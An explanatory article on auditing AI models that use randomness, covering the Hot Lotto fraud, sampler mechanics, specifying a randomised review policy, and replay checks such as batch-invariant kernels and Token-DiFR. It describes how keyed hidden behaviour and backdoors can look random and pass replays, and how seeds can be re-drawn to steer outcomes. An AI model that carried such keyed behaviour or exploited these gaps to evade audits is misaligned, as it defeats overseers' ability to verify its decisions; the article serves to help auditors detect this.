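# Auditing AI models that use randomness: telling an intended random policy from hidden misbehaviour

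## How randomness enters a model and what an auditor must tell apart

Many AI models act partly at random by design. A chatbot samples each word from a probability distribution, an image generator starts each picture from random noise, and a system that screens insurance claims may pick some at random for human review. Auditing such a model means checking that it follows the random rule its operators intended and that nothing else determines its choices. The second is harder to check because behaviour that follows a hidden rule can look just as random as behaviour without one.

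This problem is older than language models. The computer scientist Edward Felten illustrated it in Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* with an example from airport security. Suppose officials are supposed to search 5% of travellers at random, and they tell one traveller that she was picked by chance. How can she know that nobody singled her out? If the rule were public and involved no chance, she could apply it herself and compare results. She can't do that with a random rule, because it allows her either to be searched or to be waved through.

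Felten's example also has a secret list of people whom officials always search, and counting searches doesn't help much in detecting it either. If 100 of a million travellers are on the list, the expected number of searches rises from 50,000 to 50,095, but chance alone moves the count by about 200. Felten's point was that a process can be unpredictable beforehand and still checkable afterwards. Cryptographic commitments made before the draw can achieve this.

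### A lottery that was random on most days

The hidden rule was real in the Hot Lotto fraud, named after an American lottery game. Eddie Tipton was information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association and wrote software for the computers that drew its winning numbers. According to an account in Artful Living, those computers were supposed to take a reading of radioactive decay from a Geiger counter and use it as the *seed*, or starting number, of a *pseudorandom generator*. Such a generator is a deterministic program that turns a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. The seed fixes the whole sequence, so all the real chance in the machine came from the Geiger counter.

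Tipton's code bypassed it. According to the State of Wisconsin's *Criminal Complaint* (2016), a modified file on the state's machines checked whether it was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, after 8 p.m., and a Wednesday or Saturday. When all three conditions held, the program built its seeds from facts an insider could know in advance, such as the machine's name and the game's range of numbers. Wisconsin's Megabucks game had two draws a week, or roughly 310 between December 2007 and December 2010, and four of them met the conditions. The results of those four looked ordinary (the first was 7, 10, 35, 38, 45 and 49). For the Hot Lotto draw of December 29, 2010, this method cut 10,939,383 possible combinations to a few hundred. Tipton set a test computer to the date and time of a coming draw, ran the program repeatedly, and wrote down the results.

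An outside firm had examined the software, and accounts differ on how the code got past it. ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging* cites an investigator's affidavit that the code was installed after the audit. The Wisconsin complaint also states that the file on the machines was not the one the association had sent out for verification. In the complaint, Robert Rhodes, the friend who claimed the 2007 jackpot, says Tipton told him that the substitute matched the legitimate file in size and in checksum, a short number computed from a file to reveal changes. Tipton says he inserted the code once and the testing firm then approved it. Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Lottery Machines*, stressed that the non-random draws began only after the audit was over. Whichever version is right, watching the output on an ordinary day would have revealed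 nothing, because the machine worked properly on those days.

Tipton was caught because colleagues recognised his voice in a shop's video of a man buying a $16.5 million ticket, not because of statistics. The technical proof came later, partly by luck. The prosecutor Rob Sand recalled in A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022) that all the other machines investigators located from that period had wiped drives, but Wisconsin had left one intact. A consultant recreated the conditions of the four draws on Wisconsin's original machines and got exactly the same winning numbers. Repetition alone would not have proved tampering, since any pseudorandom generator produces the same output from the same seed. But an untampered machine would have needed the Geiger reading from that evening in 2007 to repeat its numbers, and nobody had that reading, so something other than radioactive decay had determined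 the numbers.

A *key* is the value that determines when a hidden behaviour occurs. Tipton's key was a date and time, but a key could also be a seed, a noise pattern, a customer's identifier or a secret phrase. *Randomness-keyed behaviour* looks random to an observer but is determined by a key.

### From scores to a token

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $l_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a separate piece of software, the sampler, converts the scores into probabilities:

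$$p_i = \frac{\exp(l_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j/T)}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(l_i/T)$. The number $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next steps, treating each as a single token:

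| Next step | Score | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To draw a token, the sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the options' probabilities, then picks the option whose segment contains a pseudorandom number $u$. At $T=1$, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637, escalating covers 0.637 to 0.839, asking a clarifying question covers 0.839 to 0.981, and denial covers the rest. If $u$ is 0.9, the agent asks a question. About one run in fifty ends in a denial even though the model and the sampler are working as designed. At $T=2$, the same scores lead to a denial in about one run in thirteen.

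The random number generator is the same kind of program as the one in the lottery machine. Until someone fixes its seed, the model's output is a sample from a distribution. If the seed, the model, the prompt, the settings and the details of the arithmetic are all fixed, the output is fully determined.

It matters how a seed was chosen, and an auditor can learn little about that by looking at the seed. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a US standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000, that relied on seeds the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation. Some people continued to suspect that the agency had searched for seeds that gave weak cryptography. In October 2026 Anthropic traced the seeds to an ordinary pseudorandom generator started from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda,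 2026) reproduced the result and calculated the useful measure, which is how many alternatives a dishonest chooser could have tried. Someone free to pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it, would have had about a billion options, or barely 30 bits of freedom, whereas the attack that people had worried about used 70 bits.

### Other places where chance gets in

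The sampler is only the most obvious source of variation. Some of the others involve no random draw at all.

| Entry point | What varies | Could it carry a key? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | The number drawn for each token | Yes, through the seed |
| Random input | A random number that another program passes to the model | Yes, the number itself |
| Starting noise | The noise that an image generator refines into a picture | Yes, a pattern in the noise |
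| Identifiers in the prompt | Names, account numbers, session codes, dates | Yes, though they only look random |
| Hardware | Rounding in the last digits of the scores | Poorly, because it is hard to steer |
| Training | Initial weights, order of examples, neurons switched off at random | Not at run time, when these draws are over |

Hardware noise can look like random choice. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and different chips round differently. *EigenAI* (2026) reports tests in which 10,000 runs on one type of graphics processor matched to the last bit, while scores from two different types differed by about 0.0000001. A difference that small matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but once one token changes, everything after it can change too. Hydari and Iqbal describe another cause. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can alter the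 order of the arithmetic. Other users' requests can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, even when the sampler always takes the most likely token.

A model told to choose at random can also try to supply the randomness itself, but this works badly. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server about 70% of the time and two others almost never. An attacker who watched the patrol and then struck the least-inspected server would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% against a patrol that chose evenly. They also found that strong models could convert a random number they were given into the right distribution.

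### Calibration, independence and unpredictability

The patrol failed on *calibration*, the property that an action occurs at the intended rate. People usually check calibration first, but it doesn't guarantee randomness. A coin that alternates between heads and tails gives exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, so its calibration is perfect. But it lacks *independence*, the property that one choice carries no information about another choice or about inputs it should ignore, because it always lands heads after tails. It also lacks *unpredictability*, the property that nobody who might gain from foreseeing a choice can do so, because anyone who has seen two tosses can predict the next.

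Real models behave like milder versions of this coin. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for digits from 0 to 9 and showed it all its earlier answers, each digit came up roughly equally often. But the model tended to jump away from digits it had just given, so each answer made the next somewhat more predictable.

A careless setting can also make samples dependent on one another. *Break Step* (2026) describes how this happens in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, when an operator attaches the same seed to every request. Each request creates its own random number generator in the same starting state, so all of them draw the same random numbers at the same steps. Each output is a fair sample on its own, but the outputs are not independent, so an auditor who sends one prompt a thousand times with one seed learns roughly what a single run would have shown.

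Unpredictability differs from the other properties because it depends on what a particular person knows. Suppose a good pseudorandom generator replaces the alternating coin. It produces heads and tails at the right rate, and ordinary tests find no link between tosses, but anyone who holds the seed can work out the whole sequence in advance. Asking a model to invent the seed doesn't solve this. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an adversary who knows the prompt or has enough access to the system can predict the seeds a model generates. Unpredictability hardly matters when nobody gains from foreseeing the choice, as with the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it is the main requirement for a patrol or a lottery.

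### Three explanations for one bad output

Suppose a company wants its refund system to hold one in fifty valid claims, chosen at random, for a human check, and a customer's valid claim is held. From this case alone, nobody can tell which of three explanations is correct. The model may have made an ordinary error, misreading the customer's order history and taking the claim for a fraud. It may have picked the claim at random, as intended. Or it may have made a keyed choice, holding every claim whose account number leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 50. That rule also holds about one claim in fifty, so the overall rate looks right.

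It would help to run the claim another 100 times with fresh random numbers. The intended policy holds it about twice. A misreading holds it much more often, because the cause is in the claim itself, which is the same in every run. The account-number rule holds it all 100 times and stops when the auditor changes only the account number, which is the idea behind tests for dependence. Finding such a link would not prove intent, though, because models learn many irrelevant associations in training. If the key is in the seed, fresh random numbers hide it, and the model holds the claim about twice in 100 repeats, just as under the intended policy. The auditor then needs a record of the original seed and of what the stated rule should have done with it.

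How likely an auditor is to find a key by accident depends on where the key comes from. Some keys turn up by chance. If one seed in a thousand sets off the behaviour, 3,000 runs with fresh seeds have about a 95% chance of including at least one such seed, though the auditor still has to recognise the result as odd. Other keys work only when somebody supplies them. A secret phrase with 128 random bits will not turn up by chance in any feasible number of runs, and its holder can choose the moment and the target. Tipton's dates don't fit neatly into either group. The date itself was the key, so nobody had to type anything in, but an auditor could have run the machine every evening in March without triggering the hidden code. To see it at work, the auditor would have had to set the clock to one of Tipton's dates.

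## Stating the random policy the model is meant to follow

An auditor can call a held claim a fault only if the operators have written down how often the system should hold claims and what may influence the choice. For a model that acts at random, they have to write down a *randomised policy*, a rule that sets the probability of each action in a given situation. They should also explain why they use randomness, because it helps with only some tasks.

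### When randomness helps

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple case where randomness helps. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Someone who always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who notices, and any other fixed pattern also loses once the opponent works it out. Someone who plays each move with probability one third is equally likely to win, draw or lose each round, whatever the opponent does, so her expected score is zero.

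This protection gives up possible gains against a weak opponent. Suppose he plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and never adapts. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 per round, while playing at random still averages zero.

*Yao's minimax principle*, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao published in 1977, makes the point general. Let $A(x,r)$ be a program's output on input $x$ with seed $r$, and let $L$ be the loss, a number that is higher when the output is worse. Capital $X$ and $R$ stand for an input and a seed that vary at random. Then

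$$\min_r \mathbb{E}[L(A(X,r))] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[L(A(X,R))] \;\le\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[L(A(x,R))]$$

The middle term is the random program's average loss over all inputs and seeds. The left-hand term is the average loss over inputs with the single best seed, which can't be higher because the best seed's loss is at most the average over seeds. So if the distribution of inputs is fixed, some deterministic rule does at least as well as the random one. The right-hand term is the random program's loss on its worst input, which is the relevant figure when an opponent picks the input. In rock-paper-scissors, all three terms equal zero if both players choose each move with equal probability.

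von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, explain the difference with a computer that has too little memory. Say it has to store 20 items and has room for 10. If it always keeps the first 10, an opponent can ask for the eleventh and it fails every time. If it keeps a random 10, every request succeeds half the time. When all requests are equally likely the two rules do equally well, and when users mostly ask for early items the fixed rule is better. Nor is there anything to gain from chance if the memory is large enough for all 20. They prove that randomising beats every fixed rule when several fixed rules tie for the best worst-case result and no single input is the worst for all of them.

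This assumes what computer scientists call an *oblivious adversary*, an opponent who knows the program and how it draws its seeds but not which seed it drew. Against an opponent who knows the seed, the random rule is effectively a fixed rule. Tipton had that knowledge of his lottery machines.

Yao's principle guarantees that a good fixed seed exists, but von Oswald and colleagues note that nobody has a general, efficient method for finding it. A proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 doesn't supply one for neural networks. It shows that L = BPL, meaning that whenever a randomised program can solve a yes-or-no problem with very little memory, a deterministic program can too. A computer-checked version followed (Computational Complexity, *Complexity and Lean*, 2026). The theorem concerns problems that have a right answer, which a review lottery does not. It also gives no way to convert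 a trained network's weights. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications.

### Networks that learned to use a seed

In most AI models, the sampler adds randomness after the network finishes its calculation. Von Oswald and colleagues instead gave the network a random seed as an input, by attaching random numbers to the tokens it read. They were the first to show that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn to use such a seed.

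A network that is given a random seed may not use it, because training can set the weights that read the seed to zero. The paper therefore calls a model *properly random* only if there is at least one input for which changing only the seed changes the output. An auditor can check this by holding the input fixed and varying the seed. A single change in the output proves that the model uses the seed. If the auditor sees no change, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores the seed, because other inputs might have produced one.

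Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a set of examples, and by Yao's principle randomness can't improve on the best fixed rule there. So von Oswald and colleagues trained on a different quantity. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on input $i$, averaged over several seeds. For $n$ inputs, the quantity is

$$\left(\frac{\ell_1^{\,q}+\ell_2^{\,q}+\dots+\ell_n^{\,q}}{n}\right)^{1/q}$$

The power $q$ gives extra weight to inputs with a high average loss. For example, a fixed rule might have loss 0 on one input and 1 on another, while a random rule averages 0.5 on each. At $q=1$, which is ordinary training, both score 0.5. At $q=2$ the fixed rule scores 0.71, and at $q=100$ it scores 0.99, while the random rule stays at 0.5. Raising $q$ therefore moves training from the average case towards the worst case, without requiring a search for the worst input.

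They tried this on three small tasks:

- **Recall.** The network saw up to 20 short strings of bits, could not store them all, and then had to return one on request. With $q=1$ it gave essentially the same answer whatever the seed, so each request either always succeeded or always failed. Dependence on the seed appeared fairly suddenly at around $q=16$. By $q=32$ every request had some chance of success.
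- **Graph colouring.** Ten points lay on a ring in an unknown order, and each had to take one of three colours that differed from its neighbours' colours. Each point could see only the points next to it. Models with and without varying seeds did almost equally well at $q=1$, and the varying seeds gave a clear advantage above $q=3$.
- **Grid world.** An agent had 25 steps to find a treasure on a five-by-five grid, and then 25 more from the same starting corner. Here the experimenters computed the worst treasure position directly. The agent learned to search along different routes with different seeds and to head straight for the treasure on the second attempt. An ordinarily trained agent had the same access to seeds but took the same route every time.

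On the first two tasks, they also ran each model on many seeds and took the most common answer. This *majority voting* brought success close to 100%, even on hard inputs, because different seeds fail on different inputs. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 60% of seeds, a vote over 101 independent seeds is right about 98% of the time. Voting doesn't help a deterministic model, since it gives the same answer every time.

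In the colouring task, a model with a fixed seed that drew its colours from its output probabilities did not match the model that received varying seeds. Both used chance, but in different places, so an operator who writes only "the model chooses at random" hasn't said enough to determine its behaviour.

These were tiny networks, and the method multiplies the compute needed for training by roughly the number of seeds. The "adversarial" results for recall and colouring are for inputs at the 95th percentile of difficulty, and the very worst inputs could be harder. There seems to have been little direct follow-up. Gu and colleagues cite the work as a possible route to language models that sample properly, but warn that such training may be hard at that scale. For now, the experiments give an auditor reason to investigate when a model that had only ordinary training responds to a seed among its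 inputs, because that training gave it no incentive to randomise. The model may still have just picked up a harmless accidental association.

### How language models carry out a request for chance

Operators of language models usually write the probability into the prompt. The simplest way for the model to comply is to answer directly and let the sampler choose. This works only if the network's token probabilities match those in the instruction, and they usually don't. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45% and "0" otherwise. It answered "1" twice in 100 separate requests. All eight models they tried nearly always gave whichever answer had the higher requested probability. In a problem about assigning genetic data, five models correctly worked out that they should pick one gene 40% of the time, and then almost never picked it.

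A model like this would send almost no cases to review under a 1% rule. A test on 100 cases wouldn't expose it, because a model that follows the rule correctly would also send none in 37% of such tests.

Other studies found the same general failure. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions. When each draw was a separate request, 10 of the models failed on all 15. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that the bias of a simulated coin also changes with the wording of the request, so a correction that works for one prompt may fail for another.

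Later stages of training seem to be part of the cause. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of the OLMo 3 model for a random digit and compared the probabilities they gave to the digits 0 to 9. The version with only basic training gave each digit between 6% and 14%, while the version with further training in reasoning gave 69% to the digit 3. Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. At temperatures as high as 10, the samples still failed the statistical tests, and the answers began to lose their required format. In models that reason at length before answering, the reasoning may also settle the choice before the sampler reaches the answer.

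A more reliable method is to give the model a random number. In one example, the number was 0.639 and the model had to pick one of seven colours. It divided the interval from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and picked the fifth colour, purple. Anybody with the number can check the answer by repeating the arithmetic. Models can also write code that calls a random number generator, but the environment that ran Gemini's code appeared to use the same seed each time, which made the results repeat.

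Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, prompted the model to write its own random string and then compute its choice from it. A common method was to add up the characters' numerical codes and take a remainder. For the string "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 100 leaves 43, so a model that sends a case to review only when the remainder is 0 would let this one through. The remainder combines many slightly biased characters, and Misaki and Akiba prove that the bias shrinks as the string gets longer, provided most characters are not too heavily biased.

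They scored each model by a distance that is zero when its choices match the target exactly. When asked to produce heads 30% of the time, GPT-4o scored 0.117, the same as a coin that always lands tails. The string method lowered its score to 0.010 and lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 0.070 to 0.0015, about as good as a pseudorandom generator. In rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, DeepSeek-R1 roughly broke even with the string method and lost without it.

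However, small models often get the arithmetic wrong, and some models use only the first character of the string, which may nearly always be the same. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* traces remaining bias to recurring patterns in the strings and proposes a method that uses two seeds. Misaki and Akiba found that a model could write complicated strings at temperature zero, with no randomness in the sampler, so a string that looks random may involve no chance. Because the model writes the string itself, an auditor can use a record of it to check the arithmetic but not to confirm that chance picked the string. The specification below uses a number from outside the model because this gives the model less room to influence the result.

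### A specification for a 1% review rule

Suppose a company tells a model to send 1% of refund claims to a person for review. "Review 1% of claims at random" leaves too much open, because a rule keyed to account numbers can reach the same rate. The operators need a stronger statement about each claim $i$:

$$P(\text{review}_i \mid \text{claim}_i,\ \text{all other claims and decisions},\ K) = 0.01$$

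The bar means "given", and $K$ is everything known before the draw by the people who must not foresee the choice. The probability has to stay at 1% given $K$. Under the account-number rule, it is either 0 or 1 for anyone who can see the claim.

The operators could write the policy out as follows.

| Line | What the operators write | Test it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All claims that pass the automatic checks. Reviews prompted by suspicion carry a separate code. | Counting only the choices that chance should make |
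| Rate and tolerance | 1% per claim, with 900 to 1,100 reviews in every 100,000 claims | Comparing the observed rate with the intended one |
| Permitted errors | The model misapplies the rule in at most 1 claim in 10,000. | Estimating a failure rate too low for a small sample to show |
| Permitted source | One number from 0 to 1 per claim, from a named generator outside the model. Review if it is below 0.01. | Replaying each decision from its recorded number |
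| Inputs to ignore | Name, account number, claim number, date, amount and wording | Changing one input while keeping the number fixed, and looking inside the network for its influence |
| Independence | No choice affects another, including choices by other copies of the model. | Looking for regular gaps, clusters and matching choices between agents |
| Unpredictability | Claimants, and staff who file or approve claims, cannot learn the number before the claim is final. | Checking who had access to the generator, and whether their information predicts reviews |
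| Sampling settings | Model version, prompt and temperature zero, with no retries or voting | Running the model under the same conditions as in service |

The tolerance has to specify the number of claims it applies to. In 100,000 claims the expected number of reviews is 1,000, and a correct system will fall outside the range of 900 to 1,100 by chance in only about one period in 700. If the operators applied the same 10% tolerance to 10,000 claims, a correct system would fall outside the range of 90 to 110 in nearly three periods out of ten, so the auditor would spend her time on false alarms.

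Independence rules out picking exactly one claim from every hundred, a policy many people would consider fairer. That policy gives a rate of exactly 1%, but once the model has picked a claim, anyone who knows can be sure that the rest of the hundred will not be reviewed. With independent choices, about 37% of batches of a hundred contain no review, 37% contain one and 26% contain more. When language models make several choices in one answer, they tend to keep the count more regular than independent choices would. Yang and Zhang asked for ten choices at a time, each with a 15% chance of being "1", and most models gave exactly one "1" in far more than the 35% of batches expected under independence.

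The sampling settings can change the policy completely. Suppose the operators let the sampler make the choice after all, and tune the model to give "review" a probability of 1% at temperature 1. With the same scores, temperature 0.5 cuts the rate to 0.01% and temperature 2 raises it to 9%. At temperature zero the model never sends a claim for review. Majority voting would almost never send one either, because "review" would have to win more than half the votes with a 1% chance on each. If the random number comes from outside the model, the model only has to compare it with 0.01, so temperature zero is the right setting. For a rule this simple, the company could also have ordinary code make the comparison instead of the model.

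## Securing the source of randomness and replaying the run

The refund specification lets an auditor check any decision by *replay*, which means running the model again with the recorded input and random number to see whether it produces the recorded output. A mismatch is weak evidence of misbehaviour if innocent differences between the two runs could also have caused it. The outputs can also match when somebody has picked the random number to get a result they wanted, so a match does little to show that the decision was properly random.

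### Why identical requests get different answers

At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token, so the seed no longer matters. Identical requests should then get identical answers, but they often don't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained in September 2025 that the cause is rounding.

A computer that keeps only three digits of any number would store 1,230 + 23.4 as 1,250, because the exact answer, 1,253.4, has too many digits. Real computers keep more digits but also round, so the total of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself before adding the 0.1 gives 0.1. In one test, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders gave 102 different totals.

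When language models are in normal use, the order of addition does not depend on which of the graphics processor's many cores finish first, although many engineers blame this for the order changing between runs. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same bits every time.

The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling together. With a large batch, each core can compute one request's whole sum. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial totals afterwards, which changes the order and therefore the rounding. The server as a whole is still deterministic, since the same full set of requests always produces the same results. But an auditor sends only her own request, and she can't see or control what other users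 send at the same moment.

The effect is large over a long answer. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, for 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and more differences followed. A one-word refund decision has far fewer chances to diverge than a long biography, though it could still flip if the model rated two options almost equally likely.

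The remedy is to fix the order of the additions. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, and a *batch-invariant* kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, when the model combines information from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel that needs four cores might divide the tokens into four pieces of 250, but on a busier server it might not divide them at all. The batch-invariant kernel uses a fixed piece size of 256, so it always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. The kernels were slower, and a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers.

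An auditor who can arrange this should do so, using the same type of chip and the same software version as the original run, because rounding still differs between chips. She can then verify a replay by checking that two files are identical. But many operators use mixed hardware and won't accept the slowdown, so she also needs a check that allows for rounding differences and little else.

### Gumbel-max sampling

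The tolerant check depends on how the sampler uses its seed. Dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments is one way to draw a token, but Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that most modern serving programs, including vLLM, use another method because it runs faster on graphics processors. *Gumbel-max sampling* gives every token its own random bonus and picks the token with the highest total:

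1. The model computes a score $l_i$ for each token.
2. The sampler removes any tokens that the settings rule out, for instance all but the 50 highest-scoring.
3. From the seed, it draws a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each remaining token and turns it into *Gumbel noise*, $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$.
4. It multiplies the noise by the temperature $T$ and adds it to the score.
5. It outputs the token with the largest total, $l_i + T g_i$.

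Here is the customer-support agent again, at $T=1$ and with denial left out so that only three next steps remain:

| Next step | Score | Probability | $u$ | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.649 | 0.30 | −0.186 | 2.314 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.206 | 0.80 | 1.500 | 2.850 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.145 | 0.60 | 0.672 | 1.672 |

Escalation wins, although looking up the order was three times as likely. Another seed would give other noise and perhaps another winner.

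This procedure chooses each token with the probability in the third column. To see why, let $E_i = -\ln u_i$, which behaves like a random waiting time with an average of 1. The token with the largest total is also the token with the smallest $E_i / \exp(l_i/T)$. This quantity is like the time until a randomly set alarm clock goes off, where clock $i$ goes off at an average rate of $\exp(l_i/T)$ times an hour. The chance that clock $i$ goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the sampler's formula for $p_i$. In the example the rates are 12.18, 3.86 and 2.72, so the first token is chosen with probability 12.18/18.76, or 0.649.

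The seed fixes all the noise, so when an auditor replays the run with it, only the scores can differ, and rounding changes those very little. In the example, escalation leads by 0.536, so a rounding error in the third decimal place can't change the winner.

### Checking an answer against its seed

Karvonen and colleagues built a test on this, which they call *Token-DiFR* (for "divergence from reference"). The auditor feeds the prompt and the whole recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model. That single pass gives the scores at every position, typically with three to five times the throughput of generating the text. She regenerates the noise from the seed and works out which token $\hat t$ should have won at each position. If the record shows a token $t^*$, its score is

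$$\delta = (l_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (l_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The score is zero when the two tokens agree, and otherwise it measures by how much the recorded token lost. If the support agent's log shows "escalate", $\delta$ is 0. If it shows "look up the order", $\delta$ is 0.536, even though that is the most likely action and nobody would question it without the seed. Every position starts from the recorded text, which prevents the problem seen in the Feynman answers, where one flipped token affected everything after it.

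Calibration on trusted hardware shows how large a score should cause concern. The experimenters first ran three open models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, in setups they knew to be honest. They used two kinds of graphics processor and divided the work among the chips in different ways, to see how large the scores could get from rounding alone. They then ran setups with a deliberate fault and compared average scores over batches of tokens, allowing about 1% of honest batches to trigger a false alarm.

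In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates. The main fault tested was *quantisation*, storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves money but lowers quality somewhat. When 4-bit weights replaced 16-bit ones, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish the faulty setup from the honest one almost perfectly. A wrong seed was detectable within 100 to 500 tokens. Quantising only the model's working memory, a milder fault, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because more than 95% of tokens can still match under small faults and only the rest provide evidence.

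Anthropic disclosed such a fault in 2025. A bug had kept its servers from picking the most likely tokens, so some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and it went unnoticed for weeks. Tests that compare distributions without a seed can also catch large sampling errors, but they leave an operator more room to adjust one setting to mask another.

The weakest results came from the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest baseline mixed two types of chip. Rounding differences were then so large that the average score could not reliably reveal a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. Matching the auditor's hardware to the operator's fixed this. On the same model, one widely used program differed so much from the others that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest baseline, so somebody has to decide how much variation counts as harmless. An auditor looking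 for rare misbehaviour should also examine the largest individual scores, because one bad token in ten thousand can go unnoticed in a batch average.

The test needs the model's weights, the operator's exact sampling code and a seed for each request. An outsider without seeds can still run it at temperature zero, where there is no noise to regenerate. That catches honest mistakes but does not show how the service behaves at the settings customers use, so an audit should require seeds from ordinary traffic. The experiments left out *speculative decoding*, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts text for a large one to accept or reject.

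### What a successful replay leaves open

A successful replay shows that this model, prompt, settings and seed produce the recorded output, apart from rounding differences. That rules out a secretly substituted model, an edited log and a broken sampler.

A successful replay doesn't show that the model is benign. If the weights contain a backdoor, so does the auditor's trusted copy, and both produce the same bad output. Suppose the refund system's log holds a random number of 0.4127 for a claim that went to review. Rerunning the model gives "review" again, so the replay succeeds. But the stated rule sends a claim to review only if its number is below 0.01, so the model broke its policy. The auditor should therefore also apply the rule to the logged number, using a few lines of her own code. This check needs no graphics processor or tolerance for rounding, so she can run it on every claim in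 the log.

Replay also doesn't show that the seed was chosen honestly. Someone who dislikes the first result can draw again and record only the second seed. If a rule selects 1% of claims for review at random, one more draw spares a friend's claim from review 99 times in 100. Getting a particular claim held for review takes 100 draws on average. Either way, the log contains a single seed that passes every replay. Joshua Kroll, Felten and colleagues raised this problem in a 2016 law article. They point out that a machine that tumbles numbered balls produces only a few results per hour of work, while a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes.

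Eddie Tipton's rigged lottery draws replayed perfectly as well.

### Testing the generator

The fault may also lie in the program that generates the random numbers. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) shows that even a small fault there can do serious damage.

They chose *randomised smoothing*, a method for guaranteeing that small changes to an image won't alter a classifier's answer. The method adds random noise to the image thousands of times and records how often the most common answer comes up. If that share is $p$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer is safe against any change smaller than the radius

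$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58. The guarantee assumes that the noise really follows a bell curve. If it bunches too closely around zero or leans to one side, it may miss the directions in which the classifier fails, and the certificate promises too much.

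The experimenters made small changes to the default random number generator in NumPy, a standard numerical library, and then certified 500 images. The crudest version inflated one image's certified radius 81-fold. The two versions that were hardest to detect inflated the radius by up to about 18-fold and 6-fold, and by at least half on 9% and 7% of images, respectively. None of the changes noticeably affected the classifier's accuracy, which is what most operators would check.

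The standard way to check a generator is a set of 15 statistical tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Three of them, which check the balance of ones and zeros and runs of the same digit, can be used on samples as short as 100 bits. The two subtlest versions passed at that length, and their pass rates fell clearly only beyond 100,000 bits. At a million bits, all three tests detected both versions, which passed the simplest test about 30% of the time. NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 98% of the time.

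A "pass" on a randomness test means little without the sample size, because a small bias is hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose a flaw makes ones appear 49.85% of the time instead of 50%. In 100 bits, the flaw lowers the expected number of ones by 0.15, while chance alone moves the count by about 5. In a million bits, the flaw lowers it by 1,500, while chance moves it by about 500.

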